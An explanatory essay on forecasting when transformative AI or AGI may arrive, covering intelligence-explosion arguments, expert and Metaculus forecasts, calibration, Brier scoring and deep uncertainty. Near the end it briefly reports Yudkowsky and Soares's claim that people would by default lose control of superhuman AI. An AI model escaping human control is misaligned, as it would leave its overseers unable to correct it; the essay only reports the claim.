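# Which questions about the timing of transformative AI can be answered under deep uncertainty

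## Transformative AI, the intelligence explosion and how forecasts are stated

Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the shift to farming or industry did. Modellers often replace this definition with something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. The review uses a more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Unlike transformative AI, AGI is defined by what a system can do, not by how much it changes the world.

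National policymakers, investors and the heads of AI laboratories have plans that depend on when transformative AI arrives. A timing question is about when an event will happen, or how likely it is to happen by a given date. For AI, people have to ask timing questions under deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities that go into it or the value of the outcomes.

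Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. In spring 2026 the median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, expected an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff to arrive during 2027. The forecasts were made about half a year apart, but most of the public evidence behind them was the same. Part of the gap exists because the two groups were dating different events, but part of it is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

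### Capability, deployment and social change

An AI forecast can refer to any of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system and perhaps without outsiders knowing. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

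Years can pass between these moments. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a capable enough AI might help speed up its own adoption, so past delays are a weak guide to future ones. But they show how a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, since they are forecasting different stages.

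Transformative AI is by definition part of the last stage, but most published forecasts estimate when the first will happen. Anyone who reads "AGI in 2033" as "the world transformed in 2033" is making an assumption about diffusion that the forecaster may not share.

Even within one stage, the exact definition matters. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In its 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. The second definition requires only that such machines could be built, so the 69 years between the medians are not an estimate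 of how long deployment lasts, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as including economic deployment.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI progress might accelerate itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

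The word "unquestionably" is too strong. If a better designer produces a better machine, the process gets through one step, but the following steps need not be as large, since improvements may become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. The argument also needs the premise that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

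Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the premise concrete with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium each splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away; above 1 it grows exponentially. The AI counterpart of *k* is the return on cognitive work that goes back into improving AI, and Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

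- With *k* below 1 comes a "fizzle". Suppose that an amount of work *w* improves the system only by log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, the gain is 3. Feed that gain back in and the next figure is log(1,003), or about 3.001, and after that it hardly moves.
- With *k* slightly above 1 comes a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and people have some chance to react.
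- With *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment comes the explosion proper.

Quick reinvestment is a condition of its own, as the first man-made reactor shows. In Chicago in 1942 *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms emit after a delay. Had the neutrons that atoms emit at once reached the same *k* by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI the delay might be the time that it takes to train a new model or to build a chip factory. (Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy here. The pile is a simple case on which to learn the vocabulary.)

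Here, an intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. This definition is broader than Good's, because a large population of AI systems doing research could start one even if no single machine outperformed everyone at everything. It is also narrower than a general economic speed-up. Yudkowsky's example of such a speed-up is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the world economy doubles in months, though nothing in the model is smarter than a human.

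An intelligence explosion has a start, a speed and an end point, and each needs a separate forecast. The start has no natural marker, so forecasters choose a stand-in. The AI Futures Project uses the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so good at programming that the leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group separately estimates speed, measured as the time from the automated coder to a much stronger system. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, to allow for bottlenecks that a mathematical model might leave out. The end point depends on where further research stops yielding gains, and Good's argument gives no figure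 for it. An early start doesn't imply a high end point, because AI research could begin to accelerate itself in 2028 and stall soon afterwards.

### How forecasters state a date

The simplest date forecast consists of one probability and one deadline. Good made such a forecast when he said it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

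A fuller forecast is a probability distribution over years, which assigns a chance to each year and leaves some for "much later" and "never". For example, a forecaster might give an event an 18% chance of happening in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and 2% in each year from 2031 to 2050, with the last 10% left for later or never. Adding these chances in order gives the probability that the event has happened by the end of each year, which is 18% for 2027, 32% for 2028, 42% for 2029 and 50% for 2030. The median is the date at which the sum reaches 50%, here the end of 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the sum passes 10%, some time in 2027, to the date at which it reaches 90%, the end of 2050.

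The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027, but this forecaster thinks it 82% likely that the event does not happen that year, and her median is nearly four years after the start of 2027. Some readers confused the mode with the median in a well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which is a detailed scenario of superhuman AI. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", which explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

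Date forecasts tend to have a long tail of later dates, because an event that has not happened yet could be very far off but cannot be in the past. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that projected growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years, so a forecaster who moves her dates later in response to new evidence also spreads her uncertainty over more years.

A survey can elicit a probability distribution over dates in two ways. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the probability that a milestone will be reached before a given year (fixed years), and others for the year by which it will be feasible with a given probability (fixed probabilities). In principle both methods produce the same distribution, but in practice the wording changes the answers. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and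 a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the 2047 date omits the chance they gave to a much earlier arrival.

### Calibration and scoring

One outcome can't show whether a probability was right or wrong, since an event given a 70% chance should fail to occur three times in ten. Many forecasts together can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. If she forecasts dates, about 80% of her 80% intervals should contain the actual date.

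Calibration alone is not enough, since in a place where it rains on 30% of days a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone to decide about an umbrella. Scoring rules reward informativeness as well. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

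The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects an average score of 0.16 if she states it (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), and a worse 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100%.

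Forecasts can be scored only once their outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus, an online platform that combines many forecasters' predictions, has shown strong calibration on questions that have already resolved, but they point out that experts have no track record on AGI itself. It may take a quarter of a century before a forecast of AGI by 2050 can be scored.

### Current forecasts and the events they date

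The forecasts below all date from 2026 except the AI Impacts survey, which was still the most recent large survey of experts when Sarma and colleagues wrote early that year. The Metaculus dates come from the platform's list of AGI questions as of late July. The expert figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, whose panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, put the same event at 2047.

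| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder: the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
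| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April to May 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", by the tests that the question lists | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", by harder tests that include robotics | October 2032 | None |
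| AI Impacts, survey of 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 | Science continues without disruption |

The November forecast, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), makes the row above it partly out of date. A company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its programmers too, so the group must now expect the automated coder earlier than it did in August. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had put his median for the coder at mid-2028.

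The conditions deserve as much attention as the dates. Until August the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention; some of its authors assumed that they did not, while its supplementary material implied that they did. Its dates now describe a world in which nobody deliberately slows down, and a reader who expects a slowdown should move them later. The 2050 from the expert panel works differently. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the halfway point only of the cases in which it arrives. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and an unconditional median would fall later. (The sum is approximate, because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

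Sarma and colleagues warn that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, because a platform has to pick tests that somebody can check. That accounts for some of the gap between 2032 and 2050, though the table cannot show how much.

A few forecasts concern the same event, or nearly the same one, and can be compared more directly. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of a group made up largely of people early in their AI careers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, using much the same definition as AI Impacts. The AI Impacts median is 17 years later, although the two surveys polled different people at different times. Two forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher come from the same month and draw on the same estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic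 was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that the event was likely in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under".

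## What makes a forecasting question answerable

METR's estimate could not settle whether Lifland and colleagues or Mowshowitz had the better forecast. The reason is partly ordinary disagreement between forecasters and partly what they were trying to forecast.

A question is answerable when its meaning is fixed and the available evidence narrows the answer enough for the purpose at hand. Four conditions have to hold, each to some degree:

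1. The wording fixes what would count as a yes.
2. The available evidence is more likely under some answers than under others.
3. There is reason to trust the method, either because it worked on similar questions that have since resolved or because it rests on a tested theory.
4. The range of answers that remains is narrow enough for the decision.

Elections come close to meeting all four conditions. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) calls them a classic subject for forecasting because they have a date, an uncertain result and an official who declares it. *The Economist*'s final forecast for the 2020 American election gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning the electoral college and a range of 259 to 415 votes, with 270 needed to win. He won 306. An embassy deciding which transition team to call first could act on the 97% figure, but the forecast was less useful to someone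 who needed to know the size of the majority, because the range was 156 votes wide.

### Wording that fixes what counts as yes

Forecasting targets usually need to be well specified and unambiguously evaluable to be worth much, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda built from the views of forecasting specialists. Many AI questions don't meet this standard. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to a Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The poll was small, and some respondents may have known more than others about the latest systems, but the definition could produce the split by itself. The poll defined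 such AI as a system that contributes to making a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human help. A model that writes much of its successor's code does contribute, but each respondent had to decide whether it contributes enough to count.

More careful definitions don't always solve the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023, which gave dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. All 2,778 respondents had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey asked 1,714 of them about machine intelligence and 774 others about labor, so the two dates come from different people in the same pool. Both questions told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on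 a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The published dates are the years at which the averaged curves reach 50%.

Taken literally, the two dates conflict. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labor, as the survey defined it, should therefore arrive at most very slightly after high-level machine intelligence. Yet the respondents dated it decades later and gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2037.

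Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents dated the automation of labor seven decades later than machine intelligence. Only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but fear of disruption would have to be very strong to explain that gap. The people asked about labor had first dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. They may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have taken automation to mean that employers actually replace people, despite being instructed otherwise. This last misreading is plausible because Sarma and colleagues made it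 too.

The gap appears in every edition of the survey. The dates for 2016 come partly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which drew on answers from 352 researchers and put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts published a fourth edition in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account from Portfolio, gives the main results of that edition.

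| Survey taken | High-level machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation of labor, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is smaller in the newest edition, but the researchers who ran it still have no clear explanation for it. Portfolio reports that only 10% of the researchers invited to take part replied, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Neither weakness would explain why two such similar questions get such different answers.

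The 2023 survey's two ways of asking for a date also gave different answers. When researchers were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away. When they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no evidence about which was more accurate. The 17-year difference between them is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers' expectations moved closer under either version. The survey is therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the year researchers expect.

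Even the headline date of 2047 depends on which questions are used. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about machine intelligence with those about labor and got a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) (not the research agenda of the same name), used a different threshold. It asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Machines could meet that threshold without being able to do the hardest tenth of tasks and without being cheaper than people.

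One way to make a question answerable is to name a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which settles what counts as a yes but makes the forecast partly one about the panel's future opinions. Another way is to use a published measurement. In the same survey, in spring 2026, the institute asked for the longest software task on METR's scale that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. But when the institute asked for the year in which AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, the medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The groups differed by up to nine years even though they all answered the same clear question.

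### Evidence that separates the answers

Evidence helps answer a question only if it would probably have looked different had the answer been different. Suppose the answers yes and no start out equally likely, and a signal arrives that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it points to yes, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 90%. A signal that is right 55% of the time would raise it only to 55%.

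Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the probability of a yes answer is *p*, the remaining uncertainty is H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Before any signal: H(0.5) = 1 bit
After a signal that is right 90% of the time: H(0.9) ≈ 0.47, a gain of about 0.53 bits
After a signal that is right 55% of the time: H(0.55) ≈ 0.993, a gain of about 0.007 bits

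The better signal carries more than seventy times as much information as the weaker one. It would cut a forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. The weaker signal would cut it only to 0.2475, a change she would struggle to notice in her own record.

Weak signals can add up. Each 55% signal multiplies the odds by 11/9, so eleven that all agree bring even odds to about 9:1, as one 90% signal does. But signals this weak rarely all agree. On average 55% point the right way and 45% the wrong way, so it takes about 110 signals to expect a surplus of eleven. The signals must also be independent, so a hundred forecasters who have all looked at the same METR graph do not count as a hundred signals.

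Much of the news about AI is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. One would expect investment in data centres to rise before an intelligence explosion in 2029, but also before one in 2045, and quite possibly before a long plateau. Rising investment can help rule out a world in which investors have lost interest in AI, but it barely narrows the range of plausible dates.

The shortage of evidence is more basic for the speed of an intelligence explosion. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases these dates largely on measured trends such as METR's, but he thinks nobody knows how fast AI will improve itself. Progress depends on research talent and computing power, and the observations so far come from a world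 without a vast surplus of talent over computing power. An intelligence explosion would depend on what happens once such a surplus exists. Alexander thinks progress could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and past data fit both outcomes.

### A method with a record, or a tested theory

Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse decades ahead because the theory they use has passed centuries of tests. Forecasters without such a theory have to rely on their track record on similar questions. Dardaman and Gupta recount how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers built a team of volunteers that beat intelligence analysts on geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament that began in 2011. Most of those questions resolved within about a year, so the result is a good reason to trust similar forecasters about an election next spring, but a much weaker reason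 to trust them about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2047.

Forecasting records can also be hard to interpret. Google ran an internal prediction market in which more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions, and its forecasts tracked events closely on 200 difficult questions. Google did not disclose the questions, so outsiders can't tell what sort of forecasting the market was good at.

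AI forecasting has at least one much-cited success. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the chess ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts, most of which did badly, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer. Chess has a single rating scale for people and programs, and Kasparov's rating was known. But the case is weak evidence for long-range forecasting, because Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data and looked two years ahead, and because people retell the story because the forecast came true. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metrics for progress toward high-level machine intelligence. There are better measurements now, but none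 includes a human champion's rating for comparison.

A forecast may also combine steps that deserve different amounts of trust. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power are useful for prediction because they follow from the economics of hardware, and that scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to its performance, have held up regularly. A forecaster therefore has decent grounds for estimating how much computing power a leading company will have in 2029. To turn that estimate into a date for an automated AI researcher, she also needs to know how much computing power would be enough to build one, and no resolved case shows this.

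AI researchers know the technology well, but as Grace and colleagues point out, their expertise is in AI research and not in forecasting it.

### A range narrow enough for the decision

Suppose informed people put the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 between 10% and 40%, and no available evidence narrows that range. An AI company has to decide whether to secure its models against theft before then. Let the work cost *C* and prevent a loss of *L* if the explosion comes. The work is worth doing when the probability times *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when the probability is above *C*/*L*.

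If the loss would be twenty times the cost of acting, the company should act at any probability above 5%. The whole range from 10% to 40% lies above that, so the question is answered. If the loss would be four times the cost, the cut-off is 25%, which falls inside the range. The company then needs to know whether the probability is above or below 25%, and nobody can tell it.

A very uncertain date may still be useful. A government can learn from the 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence that children now at school could see it arrive during their working lives, but it can't use those dates to choose which year to start a retraining programme. A forecaster who moves her median from mid-2028 to early 2029 may be reporting a difference finer than her evidence supports. One of Tetlock's rules for forecasters, as listed by Dardaman and Gupta, is to distinguish as many degrees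 of doubt as the problem permits, "but no more".

### Four kinds of question without an answer

Questions lack answers for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different response. (This sorts questions by what is missing; Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, by contrast, sort AI predictions by what they claim.)

- An ill-posed question has no answer because its words refer to nothing, or to several things at once. "When will we have AGI?" is ill-posed until someone picks a definition. It has to be rewritten before anyone can forecast it.
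- Some questions are merely unanswered so far, because the evidence is within reach and nobody has collected it. Why AI researchers date tasks and occupations so differently may be one of these. AI Impacts could put both questions to the same people and ask them to explain their answers.
- A question is unanswerable with present evidence when its meaning is clear and the evidence that would decide it does not exist yet. How fast AI will improve itself belongs here, on Alexander's account. Once AI systems do most AI research, people will be able to measure it, though that may be too late for many of the decisions that depend on it.
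- A question is unanswerable in principle when no evidence that anyone could obtain in time would narrow the answer beyond some limit.

Tetlock's first rule is to triage, which means working on questions where effort is likely to help. A forecaster can easily waste months modelling a question that needed a better definition, or abandon one that needed a week of archival research. A question that can't be answered with present evidence can also become easy after one good experiment, and one that seems unanswerable in principle sometimes only needs better instruments.

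### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. He called the measurable kind "risk". A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows that a nearly constant share of them will, so he can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" only for situations, including many business decisions, that have too few similar cases to work out a frequency. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

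John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in a 1937 article. He used "uncertain" for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, where he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability. In this sense, he wrote, roulette was not uncertain and the weather was only moderately so.

The term deep uncertainty comes from policy analysis. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, uses it for ignorance or disagreement about models, probabilities or values. This is broader than Knight's idea in two ways. Disagreement alone is enough, so a minister faces deep uncertainty if one adviser is confident that the chance of an event is 10% and another is just as confident that it is 90%. People can also face it when they agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it would be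 good.

Warren Walker and colleagues treat uncertainty as a scale. When uncertainty is low, analysts can assign probabilities to the possible futures. When it is higher, they can only rank them by likelihood. Deep uncertainty begins when they can list plausible futures but can't say which are more likely, and at its most extreme they can't even list them. Walker and colleagues also distinguish the degree of uncertainty from its source, which may be a lack of knowledge or variability in the process itself.

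A process can therefore involve chance without being deeply uncertain. Roulette outcomes are random, but the casino knows the odds. Deep uncertainty can also exist without chance. Informed people disagree about whether AI research currently yields enough improvement to keep a self-reinforcing process going (whether *k* is above 1, in Yudkowsky's terms), even though the answer may be a fact about the present that involves no chance.

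### Five test cases

| Question | Is the wording fixed? | Does evidence separate the answers? | Is there a trustworthy method? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | Yes | Not before the toss | Yes | 50%, firmly; the outcome itself is out of reach |
| Will the wrestler beat the boxer? | Once someone sets the rules | Yes, for anyone who looks | Partly | Unanswered so far |
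| Will it rain here on this date next year? | Yes | Only through the season | Yes | A firm base rate; no more in principle |
| What will copper cost in twenty years? | Once someone picks a currency and treats inflation | Weakly | Partly | A wide range with present evidence |
| How heavy is phlogiston? | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Ill-posed |

Whether a question about a coin toss can be answered depends on what sort of answer someone wants. A person who asks for the probability of heads can get a complete answer, but nothing an ordinary observer can see beforehand helps predict which side will land up. This is partly a limit on what people can observe. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it lands the same way up each time, and someone who knew the machine's settings could predict the result.

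The decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. He argued that someone with no idea who would win should give the wrestler a probability of 0.5, just as she would give a coin landing heads. *The reluctance to give probabilities* (2008), a blog post on the example, observes that most people are happy with the number for the coin but resist it for the fight. One reason it considers is that the two probabilities carry different weights of evidence. If a friend who calls such fights correctly 90% of the time picks the wrestler, the probability that the wrestler wins should jump from 0.5 to 0.9. If the same friend predicts heads, the probability of heads should stay at 0.5, because nobody has any skill at calling a fair coin.

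The post suggests two more reasons why people may leave the estimate blank. They may expect to find out more easily later, if they ever need it, or they may fear looking foolish after the bout, when others point to evidence they should have considered. The post favours the second explanation. Both fit a question that could be answered but hasn't been yet. A gambler would pay to look up the fighters' records but not for a history of the coin. Whether she should state the 0.5 in the meantime or decline to give a number is a separate dispute.

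If it has rained on 30% of past days at a given place and date, 30% is a well-supported forecast for that date next year, and another year of records would hardly change it. A couple can use that forecast to decide whether to hire a tent for an outdoor wedding, but not to work out whether Saturday or Sunday will be the dry day. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they overwhelm a forecast, and that this can happen even when the equations involve no chance. The limit for day-by-day prediction is usually estimated at about two weeks, and better instruments would extend it only a little because errors at small scales grow fastest.

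Keynes was right, for most of a mining company's purposes, that future copper prices can't be forecast. A forecaster in 1937 would have needed to foresee a world war, and one today would need to know which mines will open and what will replace copper in wiring. But his claim that there is "no scientific basis" for any probability is too strong. Past prices and the cost of mining make some prices very unlikely, and even a wide range of plausible prices is enough to reject a sales pitch that depends on copper costing a hundred times as much in real terms.

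A forecasting question can't be answered if it asks about a property of something that doesn't exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and its weight seemed measurable. Because metals grow heavier when they burn, some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier then showed that burning metal takes up oxygen, so there was no phlogiston to weigh. Giving a 50% chance that phlogiston is heavier than air would be a different kind of mistake from a bad forecast, because no observation could settle the question. The chemists could find this fault only through better chemistry, not by rereading the question.

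"When will AI reach human-level intelligence?" may have a milder version of the same fault. It assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that machines will one day match people on it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that intelligence is hard to define and measure even in humans. Asking about tasks or occupations avoids that assumption, although the AI Impacts surveys show that this approach has its own difficulties.

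## Why "whether" may be easier to answer than "when"

A forecaster may be confident that an event will happen and still have no idea of the date. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this position on the intelligence explosion in 2011, in a discussion that followed his interviews with the mathematical physicist John Baez. Baez was deciding how much time to give to environmental problems and wanted a rough idea of how soon AI might arrive. Yudkowsky told him he had "no idea when AI is going to show up". He later wrote on Baez's blog that he had no logical way of knowing the timescale and was reluctant to make one up. The timescale seemed to him much harder to guess than whether an intelligence explosion would occur.

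He did not leave the date entirely open. He told Baez that he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if AI took another century, unless civilisation collapsed first. Anyone who inferred a median date from the way he planned his work, he added, would probably get something like 2030. Both remarks fit a constant chance of about 3.6% a year, which gives 50% by 2030 and 97% within a century. (Some readers replied that a widely spread probability is simply the technical way to say "I don't know".)

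In 2021 Yudkowsky gave his reasons more fully, in an imaginary conversation set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted human-level AI for about 2010. "AGI eventually", Yudkowsky wrote, seemed to be a rare predictable fact about the future. Researchers keep working on the problem and make slow progress, and human brains show that it has a solution. He did not call this a logical necessity, only the way to bet. As for dates, he thought that people almost never get them right until an invention is about two years away, and often not even then. (His criticism of Moravec's method, which compared computers with the brain, is a separate matter.)

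Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls. In passages quoted in *Book Review*, they say that it is relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and to predict that somebody will eventually do it, but that predicting exactly when has proved much harder. Their main easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that if someone built superhuman AI, people would by default lose control of it.

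Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a hard call in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. The physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions, wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. They also warn against treating an unknown date as a distant one. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

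Szilard's case differs slightly from this lesson because the date of the bomb depended partly on how the American government responded to warnings like his, so in 1939 there was not yet a fixed date to discover.

### An argument with no rate in it

The argument for "eventually" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The thing is possible. For AGI the evidence is the human brain, a physical object that already does what the machine would have to do.
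2. People keep trying to build it.
3. Their efforts accumulate, so later attempts start closer to the goal.
4. Therefore somebody eventually builds it.

None of these lines mentions a unit of time, and all of them could still be true if progress were a hundred times slower. In October 1903, *The New York Times* remarked somewhat sarcastically that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Taken literally, the newspaper's prediction was right that people would fly but wrong about when.

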